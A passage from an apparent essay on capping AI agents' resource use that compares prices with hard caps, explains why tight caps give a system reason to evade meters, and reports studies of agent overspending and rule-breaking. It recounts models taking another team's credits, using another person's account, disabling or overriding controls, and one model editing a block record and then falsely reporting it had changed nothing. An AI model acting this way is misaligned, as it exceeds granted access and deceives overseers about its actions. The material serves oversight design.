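An average limit also allows individual jobs to run very long, as sometimes happens with the earlier example of a search that continues until it succeeds. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) describes how to write stricter limits into an objective. The system tracks how much it has used so far, and any run that exceeds the limit incurs a penalty. If the penalty is high enough, the best policy stays within the limit.

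The penalty needed to keep a system within its budget depends on the stakes. If hours have no other price, the penalty for passing 10 hours must exceed $37 in the $100 search and about $368,000 in the $1 million search. An enforced cap doesn't require choosing a penalty, because the system cannot exceed it.

### Free hours below the cap

A system that optimizes its score has a reason to use every free hour that helps at all. Suppose the publisher sets the cap at 108 hours, to allow for million-dollar searches, and the next search is worth only $100. A system charged $2 an hour would commit to 16 hours, while a capped system would commit to all 108. The extra 92 hours would add about $20 of expected value and cost the publisher $184.

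Lowering the cap to 16 hours would prevent this waste but give a million-dollar search a 20% chance of failure. The publisher would accept an expected loss of about $200,000 to save $184 in computing. A price avoids both mistakes because the system compares the price of each hour with what that hour is worth to the job.

The price doesn't set a maximum, though. If the returns curve differs from what the publisher expected, the million-dollar search might take 2,200 hours or 36,000 instead of 108. With a cap, the publisher knows the maximum before the search begins, without knowing the stakes or the curve. A cap also works on a system that doesn't respond to the size of a charge. Jayarao and colleagues' translation model, for example, stayed within its limit of two translations per question throughout.

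A cap limits only the quantity it applies to. A cap of ten hours per search still allows 10,000 hours if the system can start 1,000 searches, so the publisher also needs a cap on the whole account. For some resources a cap is easier to apply than a price, because a limit of zero doesn't require a meter. For example, the publisher can withhold an agent's email account even though nobody can measure how much influence the agent would gain by email. Weitzman makes a similar point about pollution from open-pit mines, where it is hard or impossible to measure how much seeps into the ground but fairly easy to check that a mine has installed the required equipment.

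### What an extra hour is worth

Both a price and a cap give the system a reason to find unmetered hours. Under a price of *p*, one unmetered hour is worth at most *p*, because the system could have bought a metered hour for that amount. Under a cap, it is worth the shadow price, which has no such ceiling. The table compares a $2 price, a 10-hour cap, and a price chosen to give exactly 10 hours, assuming that unmetered hours are free.

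| Restriction | Value of success | Metered hours | Value of one unmetered hour | Value of unlimited unmetered hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 an hour | $100 | 16 | $2 | $52 |
| $2 an hour | $1 million | 108 | $2 | $236 |
| 10-hour cap | $100 | 10 | about $3.70 | $37 |
| 10-hour cap | $1 million | 10 | about $36,800 | $368,000 |
| Price that gives 10 hours | $100 | 10 | about $3.70 | $74 |
| Price that gives 10 hours | $1 million | 10 | about $36,800 | $736,000 |

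When the stakes rise from $100 to $1 million, the value of an unmetered hour doesn't change under the $2 price, because the system buys more metered hours. Under the cap, that value rises by a factor of 10,000. A publisher who tightly caps an important job therefore gives the system a strong reason to get around the cap.

The last two rows show that the pressure comes from holding an important job to 10 hours, whether the publisher uses a price or a cap. A price that gives 10 hours creates the same demand for one more hour as the cap, but it doubles the gain from escaping altogether. Escaping the cap gains the system only the hours beyond the tenth, while escaping the price also removes the charge for the first ten, so a charged system has a reason to hide all of its use.

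These figures matter only if the system can get around the restriction, because a cap it can't break is safe however much is at stake. A cap that depends on a meter the system can alter is no safer than a price.

### Setting a limit before the facts are known

The $2 price in the table fixes the value of the last hour and lets the number of hours vary, while the cap does the reverse. Weitzman asked which is better for a planner who has to choose before knowing what each would cost. The two are equivalent if the planner has complete information, but they lead to different results when the planner is wrong. Choosing the right price takes exactly as much information as choosing the right quantity.

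Weitzman's planner wants to obtain a good such as clean air. For the publisher, the good is computing time left unused. Restraint costs the system some value and spares other people some harm. Let *v* be how fast the marginal return falls with each hour, *h* how fast the harm from another hour rises, and *σ*² the variance of the publisher's error about the marginal return. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a cap then becomes

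Δ = *σ*²(*v* − *h*)/(2*v*²)

A hard budget cap is better than a price when the harm from extra resource use rises faster than the marginal return falls, and a price is better in the opposite case.

For example, suppose the publisher expects 10 hours to be about right. At that point, another hour adds either $4 or $2 to the value of the search, with equal probability, and this amount falls by 50 cents with each further hour. At a price of $3 an hour, the system uses 12 hours in the first case and 8 in the second.

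If every hour costs $3 in rent and electricity, the price is better than a 10-hour cap by an average of $1, because it moves hours to the searches where they are worth more than $3. Suppose instead that the search runs on a server that also takes customers' orders and slows down as the search uses more hours. An additional hour does no harm at 8 hours of use, $3 of harm at 10 and $6 at 12. If the price leads the search to run for 12 hours, the two hours beyond the cap bring $7 of value and do $9 of harm. If the price leads it to stop at 8 hours, the two hours saved would have brought $5 of value and done $3 of harm. The cap is $2 better in both cases.

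The cap's advantage grows when harm rises more steeply with use. If the server fails completely at 11 hours, the publisher can't risk letting the system discover by trial how much it would pay to use 12. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for flights would get them from whoever could fly most cheaply, but too few planes might come, which would be disastrous. Ordering airlines to supply a fixed number would waste some money but still be better.

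A cap is also preferable when returns are nearly flat. When *v* is close to zero, a small error in the price leads to far too much use or far too little, as with the archive of scanned letters. Weitzman adds that planners have another reason to prefer quantities when they are unsure how strongly producers will respond to a price. A publisher running an unfamiliar AI system is similarly unsure how strongly the system will respond.

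In another footnote, Weitzman shows that quantities gain an advantage when the cost of producing the good tends to be high at the same times as its benefit. For the publisher, the good is restraint, so this means times when restraint hinders the system most and also prevents the most harm. For instance, a system that has found a way to take over a competitor's supplies might value extra money far more than usual, and other people would have more reason than usual to keep the money from it. A price would let the system spend more at that time.

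Prices work better than caps when many independent users share the harm. If the publisher runs 100 searches, their errors partly cancel out, and a single price directs hours to the searches that gain most from them. A price also suits electricity, because each extra hour of use adds about as much to the bill and to emissions as the hour before. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, reports that most economic studies of carbon dioxide emissions strongly favour a tax over a cap, because the harm per tonne hardly changes with the amount emitted. Emissions over five or ten years add only a tiny fraction to what is already in the atmosphere.

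Companies have mostly managed their own operations by setting quantities rather than prices. Weitzman remarked in 1974 that firms almost never allocate resources internally by setting prices and letting divisions maximize profit. Ford and General Motors had each tried this on a small scale about ten years earlier, then returned to ordinary planning. This is some evidence against Drexler and Miller's proposal for markets inside computers, although Weitzman allowed that firms may exist precisely to handle work that prices handle badly. Software can also keep accounts much more cheaply than a car company could in the 1960s.

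Weitzman's analysis assumes that the planner can measure what producers do, so it does not account for the incentive to cheat. The table shows that this incentive grows quickly when a cap restricts an important job.

### Overruns that nobody intended

Many agents have run with no working cap. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases, taken from the public bug reports of 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026, in which a language-model agent spent more than its user intended. One user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending, and another lost $235 in four days. The paper's wider catalogue of 110 entries also includes feature requests and gaps that developers acknowledged. The most common problem in that catalogue was an agent that kept retrying after a failure.

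Khan searched for projects with cost problems, so the catalogue can't show how common such problems are. A second search covered 20 popular projects, chosen without looking for cost problems, and found likely cases in 12 of them, though only one person classified the cases.

Some of the projects had limits that didn't reliably cap spending. Users often capped the number of steps an agent could take and expected that to limit its spending, but one step can cost many times as much as another. In Khan's tests, step limits let spending reach as much as 1,395% of the intended budget. Other tools added up dollars correctly but checked the total only after each call returned, so they always allowed one call too many. In a test with a two-cent budget, each of five existing tools went over in all 30 of its runs. Khan's own program reserves the highest likely cost before each call, and it stayed within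 the budget in every run.

The delegation test shows how a correct budget check can fail. Three helper agents shared a budget of 0.06 cents, and each needed a call that cost 0.023 cents. In the unprotected version, each helper checked the budget, found enough money and made its call before any of the others had recorded theirs. In each of the 30 runs, they spent 0.069 cents in total. Four protected versions never exceeded the budget in 30 runs each. Two let only one helper at a time check and reserve money, and two divided the budget among the helpers beforehand. The runs were nearly identical, so they are better evidence of how the fault works than of how often it occurs.

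The protected versions also refused work that the budget could have covered. Two calls would have cost 0.046 cents, but the software reserved 0.031 cents for each, which together exceeded the 0.06-cent budget, so only one helper ran. When the software split the budget three ways, no helper had enough to reserve a call, so none ran. In a larger trial with a five-cent cap, Khan reports that the program completed 22 of 40 tasks, refused the other 18 and left about a fifth of the money unspent. More exact estimates reduce this waste, but they add roughly one to two seconds to each call.

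The largest gap concerns models that reason before they answer. Providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens, but the setting that limits the length of an answer doesn't limit these. Nothing then bounds the cost of a call, so the software can't reserve a safe maximum for it. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's controls over reasoning and using the software only as a backup. Many of the strongest models now reason before answering, so the gap affects a large share of current use.

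The failures in this research came from ordinary programming mistakes that a careful engineer can fix, and no agent was trying to escape its budget. Khan found that a simple counter with a lock kept to the budget as reliably as the more elaborate design. The advantage of the elaborate design is that a programmer can't forget the lock.

### When the permitted route is blocked

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents break limits on purpose. Ten models attempted seven office tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. Each model tried eight versions of each task, three times per version, for 1,680 attempts in all. The models took the shortcut in 86 attempts (5.1%), including some where the rules allowed it.

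Three of the tasks involved limits on resources:

- In the budget task, a team was about to run out of cloud credits, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.
- In the quota task, a model had to submit a GPU job before a deadline, and the shortcut was to use an account with higher limits that belonged to someone else.
- In the cost-shutdown task, a cost control was about to end a training run, and the shortcut was to disable the control instead of saving the work and asking for an extension.

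Three of the seven tasks, including the budget task, produced 73 of the 86 shortcuts, and the other four, including the quota and cost-shutdown tasks, produced the rest. Models therefore took money from another team's budget more readily than they broke most of the other limits, perhaps because they had a tool for doing so and it solved the problem immediately.

The largest change came when the researchers blocked the approved route, leaving the shortcut as the only way to finish the task. Shortcuts rose from 4 of 210 attempts to 37 of 210, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. A blocked route is like a cap set below what a job needs. In one blocked version of the budget task, approved savings still left a team 500 credits short, and an extension would have taken 72 hours when the team had six. GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would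 sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a blocked version of the cost-shutdown task, Kimi K2.6 edited the file that recorded the block, then reported that it had not changed the cost controls.

These results partly fit the idea of a shadow price. A shortcut is worth more to an agent that has no other way to finish, and models took the shortcut more often when that was true. They took it much less often when the researchers made it useless, even though the rules permitted it. Telling the models that the task was critical had no effect, whereas a shadow price should rise with the stakes. But the approved route was open in those versions, so a shortcut added little however much the task mattered. No version combined high stakes with a blocked route, where the pressure should be strongest according to the table.

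Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. The study tested instructions and access controls, but none of the models had an objective that charged for credits or GPU time, so the results don't show whether such a charge would have made shortcuts more or less common.

In a follow-up, the researchers gave the two Gemini models the blocked versions of the three tasks with the most shortcuts. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts. When the researchers added a procedure for reporting that the approved route was blocked, and counted a valid report as completing the task, shortcuts fell to 4 of 18 and the other 14 attempts ended in a report. A reminder of the rules also reduced shortcuts to 4, but in most attempts with the reminder, the model neither broke the rules nor completed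 the task. In one of the four shortcuts taken despite the reporting procedure, a model overrode a maintenance control, finished the job and filed its report afterwards.

### A price, a cap and a way to ask

A price and a cap can offset each other's weaknesses. Weitzman (2018) notes that a fixed price combined with a floor and a ceiling on quantity must do better than either instrument alone, and credits the idea to Roberts and Spence (1976). Each instrument is a special case of the combination, so a well-chosen combination can't do worse than either one.

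The publisher might charge $2 an hour and cap each search at 40 hours. A search with $100 at stake stops at 16 hours because of the price. The cap doesn't bind, so its shadow price is zero and it gives the system no additional reason for evasion. A search with $1 million at stake reaches the cap with a 1.8% chance of failure remaining. Another 68 hours would cost $136 and add about $18,300 of expected value, so if the stakes are real, stopping at the cap would be a mistake. The system needs a permitted way to ask for more hours, and someone who can check whether the $1 million claim exists.

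The request must earn credit in the score, or a system at its limit can still gain only by getting around that limit. Suppose the publisher gives $80 of credit for an honest report that a $100 search has failed. Under a 10-hour cap, this credit lowers the value of unlimited unmetered hours from about $37 to about $7. But if the system also pays $2 an hour, its best choice is to report failure immediately, because the first hour of searching now adds less than $2. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues avoided this problem by accepting a report only if the model had first tried the approved route. The publisher could similarly require a record of the search so far.

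A hard budget cap should still work when the price fails. If both rely on the same count of GPU-hours, one false reading makes both fail. A spending limit at the bank or the computing provider uses a separate record, and it holds even if training never taught the system to respond to the price.

Requests also help when an agent underestimates its costs, as the one repairing the typesetting software did. An editor who sees a fifth request for $4 towards a $10 repair, with $16 already spent, has good reason to doubt the estimate. The editor's time is also a resource, and meters don't record it well, so the publisher might add a small charge for each request to discourage the system from asking for one hour at a time.
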